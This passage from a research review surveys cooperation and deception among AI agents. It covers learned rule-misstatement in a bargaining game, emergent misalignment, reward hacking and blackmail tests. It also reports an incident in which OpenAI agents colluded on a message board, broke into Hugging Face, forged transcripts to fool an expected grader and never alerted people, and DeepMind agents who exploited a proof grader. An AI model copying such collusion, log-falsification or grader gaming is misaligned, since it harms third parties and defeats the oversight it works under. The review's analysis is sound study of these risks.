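It is harder to rule out that the models were repeating what they had read about famous games. Shi and colleagues told the usual story of the diners and their bill, and named the El Farol bar. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the standard payoffs and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A better test would keep the payoffs but change the story so that the model could not recognise the game.

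The office game and Anthropic's programming task come closer to this, since neither closely follows a textbook game. Yet o3 treated the office as a market. Yadav and colleagues counted 27 trading terms per 1,000 words in its private notes, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the idea that models fall back on familiar patterns even where they do not fit. The behaviour was still harmful, because o3's colleagues went without the information they needed.

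Written plans help distinguish a lie from a change of mind, but they come from the same model and could also be misleading or leave out important information. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the words in the deceptive agent's private reasoning to predict whether it would break a promise, but the predictions were no better than chance.

They then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, on the network's internal activity. It perfectly separated promises the deceptive agent meant to break from those it meant to keep. A classifier that saw only the facts stated in the prompt did much worse. However, the agent had intended to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds they compared. The probe also used activity from the moment the agent was stating its move. A network that is about to write "Defect" has to represent that choice somehow, so the probe may have detected the move itself rather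 than an intention to deceive.

Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that the role-play view lets us describe a model's behaviour in human terms fairly safely if we apply them to the character it plays. We can then say that the character lies and ask whether its lies depend on their effect, as Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires. In the diner's dilemma, Claude largely stopped making false announcements after one round in which they brought it no advantage. GPT-5.2 made them in at least 90% of its turns for all ten rounds, although its partners did not trust it and it never earned more than $2. Claude's early lies therefore look more like strategic deception than GPT-5.2's, which look more like a habit.

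## Whether trained behaviour carries over to new partners and tasks

For most of the reinforcement learning agents described so far, researchers ran the tests in the training game, often with the same partners. Agents that cooperate perfectly as a team may have learned to help others, or only to fit in with their particular teammates. Experimenters have to change the partners or the task to find out which.

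### Strangers in a familiar game

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained a group of agents together in a game, then stopped the learning and placed some of them in the same game with unfamiliar bots. The score was the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the bots. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability to do well with unfamiliar partners social generalisation. It assumes that the agents already know the game, so Melting Pot tests new partners but not new tasks.

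The suite has 21 games for two to sixteen players and more than 80 test scenarios. The researchers also trained the bots by reinforcement learning, using special rewards to make each behave in a particular way. In a version of Cleanup, for example, one bot cleans the river only while other players are cleaning. In some scenarios the tested agents outnumber the bots, and in others they are newcomers that have to adapt to the bots' habits.

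Another kind of scenario uses only copies of a single tested agent. Suppose five agents have learned to play Cleanup together, two by always cleaning and three by always picking apples. The group does well, but five copies of a picker would soon run out of apples with none of them cleaning, and a randomly chosen agent has a three in five chance of being a picker. Leibo and colleagues found a similar weakness in a chemistry game, where agents had learned specialised roles that worked only if others played theirs.

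Researchers trained two versions of each of three algorithms, a selfish one rewarded for its own score and one with a shared reward equal to the group's average score. Across the whole test suite, the shared-reward agents did worse than the selfish ones. In a stag hunt, two of the three shared-reward algorithms scored about as well as their selfish versions during training, but scored closer to random play when placed with strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, by contrast, only the shared-reward agents did significantly better than random play.

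On average, the bots earned more alongside shared-reward agents than alongside selfish ones, so the low scores do not mean that the shared-reward agents stopped helping when they met strangers. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that these agents had played badly even in training. Where the bots exploited them, the agents were altruistic (measured in points) towards partners whose points had never counted towards their reward. They had not learned to withhold help from partners that exploited it.

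Each algorithm had only one training run per game, so chance could explain some individual results. Some games also required agents to cooperate, as well as adapt to unfamiliar partners, and this made high scores harder to reach. The researchers trained another set of selfish agents directly on the test scenarios, and even these fell short of the best scores in Cleanup and one of the harvesting games.

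### Language models trained to win points

A language model starts with habits of cooperation learned from human writing, which the small networks in Melting Pot lacked. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those habits survive training. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having them play against themselves and rewarding each player only for its own score. One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers disguised by calling the moves A and B. Every model's score in that game began above the score for mutual defection and fell towards that level as training went on.

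The researchers also designed a conversational game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand gets 10 points per coin while the other gets 1. The players exchange messages, then each says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

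Players who honestly compare hands and leave all the coins to the winner average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Agents given ordinary training also ended up averaging 27.5. They had become greedy but not deceptive, telling each other the truth about their hands and then asking for all the coins.

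To correct this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a relative of LOLA. LOLA's calculations grow with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only the "advantages", which measure how much better each player did after a given move than it would on average. If Aₜ is the agent's advantage at step t and Bₜ is its partner's, ordinary training strengthens the agent's move in proportion to Aₜ. The new method uses

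Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

where β sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum in brackets is positive, and training strengthens moves that benefit the partner. If they have gone badly, training weakens those moves. The designers therefore wrote a form of reciprocity into the learning rule, though not into the reward.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split when Piche and colleagues paired agents that had trained in different ways.

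| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both scores | Sum of both scores | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of both scores | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of both scores | 44.9 | 37.1 |

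The agents trained on the sum of both scores had the same weakness as the shared-reward agents in Melting Pot. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment mostly protected themselves against greedy strangers and took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, so they had learned reciprocity rather than altruism.

The method is not yet reliable. Agents still became greedy in two of eight runs, and all three runs with Olmo3, a model from another family, ended in malformed output. Without the added term, agents became greedy in every run, even though they still played against older versions of themselves. Weis and colleagues' small networks did not need this term, but they trained against random strategies, which probably vary more than an agent's past versions.

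Deception appeared when Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, again for its own score, against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which could not learn. The small model's score rose while its partner's fell, and it sometimes misstated the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that its partner should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers ran with little reasoning, accepted this. A new agent trained in the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. The same reward thus led to greedy but honest play, false statements or cooperation, depending on the partner.

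Teaching an agent to influence its partner's learning does not by itself make the agent helpful. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a related method steered partners into exploitable play in some games and into mutually beneficial coordination in others.

### From one game to another

A change of task is a harder test than a change of partner. *MoralReason* (2025) describes an experiment in which Tennant and colleagues (2024) gave language models moral rewards in social dilemmas. Some rewards were utilitarian, based on everyone's welfare, and others were deontological, based on following a moral rule. The models applied what they had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that the training and test games were too alike for this to prove much. The objection is fair, because a model can do well in many small games by learning to read a payoff table.

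*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to tasks less like the training task. A language model trained only on number games, with explicitly moral rewards but no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on reciprocity in pairs did not have this effect. Perhaps a model trained in pairs learns to respond to one partner's last move, which is of little use elsewhere, while public goods games reward attention to a whole group.

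Practice on other games can also make agents perform worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), leading agents through progressively more complex games reduced their payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game with punishment. By contrast, letting agents send a single word raised cooperation from zero to 48.3% in a four-player stag hunt.

### Paying to warn someone else

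In economics, moral hazard arises when someone bears the whole burden of an effort that others cannot observe but receives only part of the benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a two-agent game around this problem. Each agent has its own set of options to choose from and can see how valuable each one is. One option is unsafe, but only the other agent can find out which. To do so, the other agent pays a fee and gives up its own small task, worth 0.35 points. It can then post a warning.

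Malenfant first measured how models behaved before any training on the game. In one version, scripted partners ensured that the team would succeed if the model checked its partner's case and fail if it did not. With a fee of k and a share α of the team's reward, checking changes the model's own payoff by

α − 0.35 − k

At a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.30, the model loses 0.15 points overall by checking, while its partner's share of the team reward is worth 0.70. Checking therefore meets the behavioural definition of altruism, measured in points.

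OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this formula closely and never checked when checking would have meant a small net loss of points. When checking lost them points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still checked in 46% of decisions and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to sparing the other agent an unsafe choice. The word "unsafe" may have encouraged this, since developers train such models to be careful about safety.

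Fable's generosity did not carry over even to the full version of the same game. With unscripted partners and a fee of 0.10, it checked only 27% of the time and its team never succeeded. Checking was less certain to help in this version because the team reward depends on both agents, but Fable's near-perfect record in the scripted version is still a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Malenfant then trained models to help. After imitating scripted episodes of checking, warning and choosing safely, the small model SmolLM3-3B increased its team's success rate from 1% to 65%. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to check about 75% of the time but passed on useful information only 6% of the time, so the sacrifice it made by checking rarely helped its team.

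Another method, GEPA, changed the model's instructions rather than its weights. The model reviewed its own scored episodes and rewrote its instructions to get a higher score. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded every time but almost stopped checking. Malenfant had deliberately made the most valuable-looking option the unsafe one in every training episode, and the rewritten instructions told agents to avoid that option and take the next best. Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed which option was unsafe. The table gives Muse's team success rate.

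| Muse's instructions | Unsafe option looks best, as in training | Unsafe option unrelated to value | Unsafe option looks worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 89% | 100% |
| Rewritten for a higher score | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Rewritten with CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses sets of episodes that look identical to the agents but differ in which option is unsafe, so agents can't solve them all with a rule based on appearances. It also gives credit for checking only when checking improves the outcome. Muse produced three sets of instructions this way, and with each set it checked and warned every time, whichever option was unsafe.

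However, an agent could keep helping when help was not needed. If the unsafe option looks worst, an agent that simply takes the best-looking option already chooses correctly. After CREDIT training, Opus still checked every time in that condition, although none of its checks improved on the best alternative. It had carried over the act of helping without the judgement of when help was worthwhile.

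### Winning over an audience

Training can also make unrequested false statements more common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A third model played an audience of twenty people, who chose between two competing messages. The researchers trained each writer on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", the writer also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The researchers told the writers to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the facts.

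El and Zou tested the trained models on products, candidates and news stories that had not appeared in training. They used another model, GPT-4o, to look for false claims, and had people check its accuracy. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims before | After |
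|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's false claims on the same task fell by 29% even though its posts became more popular. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26%, so its gain in votes was still accompanied by more disinformation.

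It is less clear that the false claims won over the audience. Training without text feedback made Qwen misrepresent products 57% more often in the sales task, but raised its win rate by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the false claims may also have been mistakes. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's 56% of the time, but the test did not show whether false claims were the reason.

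The experiment shows that selecting for popularity can increase falsehoods even when models are instructed to be truthful. The models kept doing the task they had been trained for, so the experiment does not show that dishonesty spreads to other tasks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The evidence for such spreading comes from other experiments. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models, most markedly GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. The effect seems to have depended on the model giving people bad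 code they had not asked for.

Training with rewards can have a similar effect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks had also made a model dishonest in other ways. Researchers call such cheating "reward hacking" because the model gets the reward without doing the task properly.

Both problems have partial remedies. According to El and Zou, other researchers reduced emergent misalignment by keeping the model close to its original version during training, but this made the model perform worse. Another approach, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The model then learns to behave that way when asked, which has less effect on its behaviour when not asked. Anthropic cites work by Tan and colleagues in which this prevented emergent misalignment, and work by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced reward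 hacking during reinforcement learning. The best wording is hard to predict, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

### Whether good conduct spreads as readily

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train good behaviour that would carry over to new situations. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a goal in fictional situations where it could succeed by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did such things 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to do so in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

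The researchers then got the same improvement from a set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This model also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

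This good conduct seems partly tied to the character of Claude. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in those cases the model was drawing on fiction about AIs in its training data.

There is evidence that good conduct can spread to unfamiliar situations, and some of the effects are large. But in these tests, good conduct meant refraining from harm. Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor *Pedagogical Games* reports whether the trained models would give up anything to help someone. None of these language-model experiments trained models to make sacrifices for others in one task and then tested whether they did so in an unrelated one, as Betley and colleagues did with harmful behaviour.

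Bad conduct spread by accident, while Kutasov and colleagues got good conduct to spread only after a good deal of work on their training data. But researchers look for harmful side effects of training because those are dangerous, and they seldom check whether a model has become more generous by accident. The contrast therefore does not establish that models learn dishonesty more readily than kindness. Leibo and colleagues did measure what strangers gained in Melting Pot, and the agents that had learned to help their own group helped strangers too.

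## Large groups of agents running unsupervised

Researchers decided which agents would interact in the experiments described so far, but in July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents began communicating without anyone planning it. OpenAI had set them to work separately on a test of hacking skill. They found a way to exchange messages, worked together to cheat, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some gave up their own runs to get information for the others, and many looked for ways to mislead the program they expected to grade them.

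Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report.

### A test that many agents could not pass

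The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and submit the flag as proof. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

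OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It left out the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents that became involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

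The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but most did not simply submit it. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and they could have passed immediately.

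One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, and it sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents could veto an action or ask others to hold off on it, but they sometimes ignored such requests and overwrote each other's work.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because agents hoped to find information about the grader there. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could give more than one.

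| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
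| Helping other agents or returning help | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the pattern is plausible. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a general way to cheat, so each could expect to benefit from what the group found. Most of the joint work was therefore self-interested cooperation, and it was collusion because it harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI.

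### An investigation that relied on one of the models involved

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the activity on the message board. OpenAI had selected nearly all of them by searching for agents that used the board. The transcripts therefore contain little about the many thousands of agents that never found it, some of which might have ignored it or refused to join.

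There was also no control group. Nobody had run the same agents on solvable tasks, for example, or run agents with a different training history, to see whether they would still help each other. The investigators could not run such a comparison afterwards because they had no access to the research model.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its selection of excerpts makes the agents' reasoning look better than it was, and they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them. These problems affect claims about motives more than they affect counts of messages.

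### Runs that ended early

Most help on the message board required almost no sacrifice from the agent giving it. Agents usually posted their discoveries even when they had nothing to gain. One extracted a real flag from its program and told the others that it matched the calculated one, which confirmed that their method worked. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to its better-funded successor.

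Other help was risky for the agent giving it. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader works. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a script that would post information about the grading to the message board. If the script malfunctioned, it could disrupt the grading and make the agent fail, and the agent would have stopped running before the information arrived. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this, and a few of their scripts posted information.

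One of these agents reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping would be "altruistic". The word may not be the agent's own, because the investigators paraphrased some of the reasoning, including this passage. METR explains that OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts.

Some agents risked their runs more directly. A few tried to take down the program they were supposed to break into, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If no easier version appeared, they could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail the task. Another agent told one volunteer it could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to do it. In a different experiment, an agent followed another's suggestion to force a restart of its own system and never reported back. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, and other agents posted warnings against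 trying it again.

The coordinator later appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part in such experiments. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that its score was already worthless, that the information would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget. It then cited fairness and the benefit to others, and apparently went ahead.

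Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described this as agents that "sacrificed their own". However, many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen their calculated flag, because they expected the grader to find it in their transcripts and fail them whatever they did next. KAM1196A and the agent that accepted "permadeath" were in this position. So was an agent with a very large remaining budget, which hesitated until others urged it on and then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

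An agent that puts its chance of passing at 2% gives up only that chance by ending its run. If the information would let a hundred others pass, the sacrifice looks very small compared with the benefit.

A "poisoned" agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, so if its run crashed first, it lost a possible pass. But the others could have passed the same way without its information, and OpenAI says that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores. Measured by score, these volunteers lost something and nobody gained, so their acts do not meet the behavioural definition of altruism. The agents, however, expected the others to gain a lot and the volunteers to give up almost nothing.

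Agents that still expected to pass are a better test of altruism. Agent 49903, which had proposed the risky experiments, seems to have been one of them. It had prepared a riskier version of its own script, which might also have tricked the grader. Minutes before submitting, it put the possible benefit below 5% and the risk of failure above 20%, and deleted the script. It had backed out when it had a score to protect. The investigators describe this as weighing the value of the discovery against its own task, but the reasoning they quote mentions no other agents. This is only one case, and the investigators do not compare how often agents with good and bad prospects volunteered.

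### Misleading an imagined grader

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions to make it look as though they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. One considered writing a "sanitized fake trajectory", a false record of its actions, and leaving it where a grader might use it instead of the real one.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained small falsifications, where the recorded result differed from what happened. All the cases the investigators found were obvious tests of the technique, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors use different logs.

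The tampering is strong evidence of an intention to deceive, even though no grader was checking the transcripts and so none was deceived. Unlike Pluribus, which can bluff at poker without reasoning about what a particular opponent believes, these agents worked out what the grader would look for and what it would conclude, then searched for a false record that would change its verdict. This fits Ward and colleagues' account of intention, because agents sure of passing would have had no reason to falsify anything.

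The agents were much less careful about people. They discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, which was recorded in the same transcripts, and did not seem interested in disguising it. In the clearest attempts to mislead people, they attached harmless-sounding descriptions to harmful files they sent to Hugging Face. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans.

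The agents also never alerted a person, although many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and some called it unethical. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting someone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. An agent may never have thought of telling anyone, so its silence was not necessarily concealment.

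Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read about the attack, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. When another agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, a third objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the plan. But such objections rarely changed what an agent did. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

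### Why agents looked for each other

OpenAI trains its models to work together through a tool that lets a model launch other agents, divide a task among them and exchange information. When the company reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own communication channel. The first known request dates from May 12, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating generalised from training with the tool to settings without it.

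Rewards then strengthened this behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common. The agents in the July test therefore ran on a model that had learned in training to use improvised message boards.

Another case occurred between those two, in mid-June. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results during a web-search task. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. This makes it less likely that the July message board was a freak event, though both cases involve the same company and perhaps similar training.

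*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which tried to reproduce parts of the incident, offers some experimental support. Telling the agents in their prompt that they had been trained to collaborate well with other agents made them ask others for help much more often. The paper calls this evidence crude. A sentence in a prompt may work quite differently from training, but the experiment did compare agents with and without that sentence.

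After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models break into systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The July agents had neither, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often the same models would do this when customers use them.

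### Why they gave as well as took

Training that rewards an agent only for its own score can explain why it reads a message board and asks for answers, since the answers it finds there raise its score. It is harder to explain why another agent posts those answers, because this training doesn't reinforce posting unless it raises the poster's own score.

A shared reward would explain both. As in the donation game, the result depends on *w*, the weight on other agents' points, and even a tiny *w* can make a sacrifice worthwhile when it benefits hundreds of agents. If an agent expects that giving up its own pass will get 300 others a pass, it gains reward on balance when *w* is above 1/300. OpenAI has used this kind of reward before, in the "team spirit" parameter of its Dota 2 system.

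But the explanation is still a conjecture. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training in which collaboration was useful, but does not say how it divided the reward among the collaborating agents. The investigators did not study the training, and OpenAI removed some details of the training from their report.

The agents may instead have been following orders. Models learn to follow instructions, and the message board was full of assignments, deadlines and permissions. Redwood Research and METR note that agents may have taken these as instructions. In an example from OpenAI, one agent had paused because it recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to grant permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "authorization" had arrived and carried on.

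The agents may have made these sacrifices out of obedience or because they had learned to value the group's success. Obedient agents would make them when told to, however small the benefit, while agents that valued the group's success would make them when they expected a large benefit, even if nobody asked. The records contain some evidence of both. KAM1196A reasoned at first that "we should obey collective" and later weighed its loss against the value to others. The first agents to leave scripts behind were acting on an idea that another agent had posted, and the coordinator had not yet assigned anyone to the project. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, only a quarter mentioned an assignment.

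Small changes in wording can strongly affect such choices. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a version of GovSim, the fishing game described earlier, in which agents could vote to remove a member of their group. Agents volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time after one added sentence and 2.5% of the time after another. Appeals to communal duty made agents more willing to remove themselves but not each other, while appeals to self-interest made them less willing to remove themselves and more willing to remove others. Recruiters that wrote about saving hundreds and keeping promises may therefore have led agents to make sacrifices they would not have made if asked differently, but the experiment cannot show whether this happened because it used another game.

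### Stories, copies and concern for others

The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and they talked about sacrifice much as characters in fiction do. A language model among hundreds of others with a shared enemy might continue the story the way fiction usually does. Neither report tests this explanation, and doing so would be difficult without tracing the agents' words back to their training data.

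The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), criticised this human-like framing in a newspaper article that VUB published in English. Her criticism is a reasonable warning about words such as "sacrifice", but some agents did crash their own runs after others had asked them to take the risk, and that behaviour still needs explaining.

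Another explanation is that most of the agents were copies of one model. An agent that knows its partner will reason the same way can expect the partner to cooperate if the agent cooperates. *Liquid intelligence* describes this as the closest thing to a consensus explanation among AI safety researchers, but objects that experiments have not found models cooperating more with copies of themselves than with other models.

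More recent evidence is mixed. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how five models treated other agents in seven settings, such as managing a subordinate or sharing a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped or comforted models of their own family more than they did other models, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. The differences were modest, at most 13 percentage points for any of the five models when averaged over the settings. None of the five was a model from the July incident.

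One of the seven settings closely matches the definition of altruism. An agent had just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second agent arrived that could not start its own work. Grok was the most willing to give up some of its jobs, followed by GPT-5.5. This willingness is evidently a poor predictor of how kindly a model talks, since GPT-5.5 showed the least concern for others across all seven settings and Grok almost never comforted a subordinate that a reviewer had insulted.

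The same setting also produced deception. When a Kimi K3 agent did not give up its place, a waiting Gemini agent sent it a fake system notice saying that the simulation had ended and that it should cancel its jobs. Receivers usually recognized such messages as fake. Nobody had told the waiting agents to lie, but they had a task they could not start any other way.

Cassel and colleagues avoid inferring that the models care about each other's welfare, which would be psychological altruism. They add that the agents in the July incident may not have distinguished between themselves and the group. If an agent treats the whole swarm as itself, ending one run for the benefit of the rest is closer to self-interest than to altruism. The investigators' excerpts do not settle this, because agents wrote both about "our" interests and about helping "peers".

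Agents from other companies also do favours that nobody planned for. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how often agents helped each other in ways that bypassed the intended workflow, and found that the differences between models depended heavily on the task. In one set of tasks, a GPT model did such favours in about 70% of cases and Claude in about 29%. In another set, based on more realistic software projects, Claude did them in 89%, the highest rate of the four models. The favours often helped the agent that asked, but some harmed other teams.

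By contrast, the copies of Claude that Anthropic gave incompatible instructions sabotaged each other. Those copies could not all succeed, whereas a general way to cheat would have helped nearly every agent on OpenAI's message board, so the difference does not show that Claude is less cooperative than OpenAI's models.

### Cheats and complaints among 100 mathematicians

Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that six Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates. They told the agents to work together and gave them a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. They also forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit, although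 the grading program was the only safeguard against it.

In the first hour, the agents properly solved 37 of the 71 problems. One agent then ran into a technical fault in the grader and found a harmless way around it. In doing so, it discovered a more serious flaw. It could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that a hard statement became trivially true while its text stayed the same, and the grader accepted the result as a proof.

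The trick spread through the library in 27 minutes, and by then no open problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter responded by checking others' work, boycotting the cheaters or filing complaints.

A false proof that passes the grader is functional deception, and it was more successful than anything the agents in OpenAI's test tried on their imagined grader. The system automatically put every accepted solution in the library for all agents to study, so an agent shared the trick by using it. Its rapid spread therefore does not show that the cheating agents were generous to each other.

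The complaints are harder to interpret. An agent that spends time checking others' proofs may be putting the group's interests ahead of its own. It may also be protecting its own interests, because every false proof took away a problem it could have solved, or it may be following the instruction against cheating. Researchers could test these explanations by letting agents see others cheat on problems where the observers have no stake, with and without that instruction.

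None of the agents in OpenAI's test reported anything to a person, while many in DeepMind's complained. The difference may come mostly from how the tests were set up, not from the models' honesty. DeepMind had explicitly forbidden cheating and given its agents official channels for discussing it. OpenAI's agents had also learned which method was allowed, but they met on a board that itself broke the rules, and those that thought of reporting the attack saw nobody to report it to.
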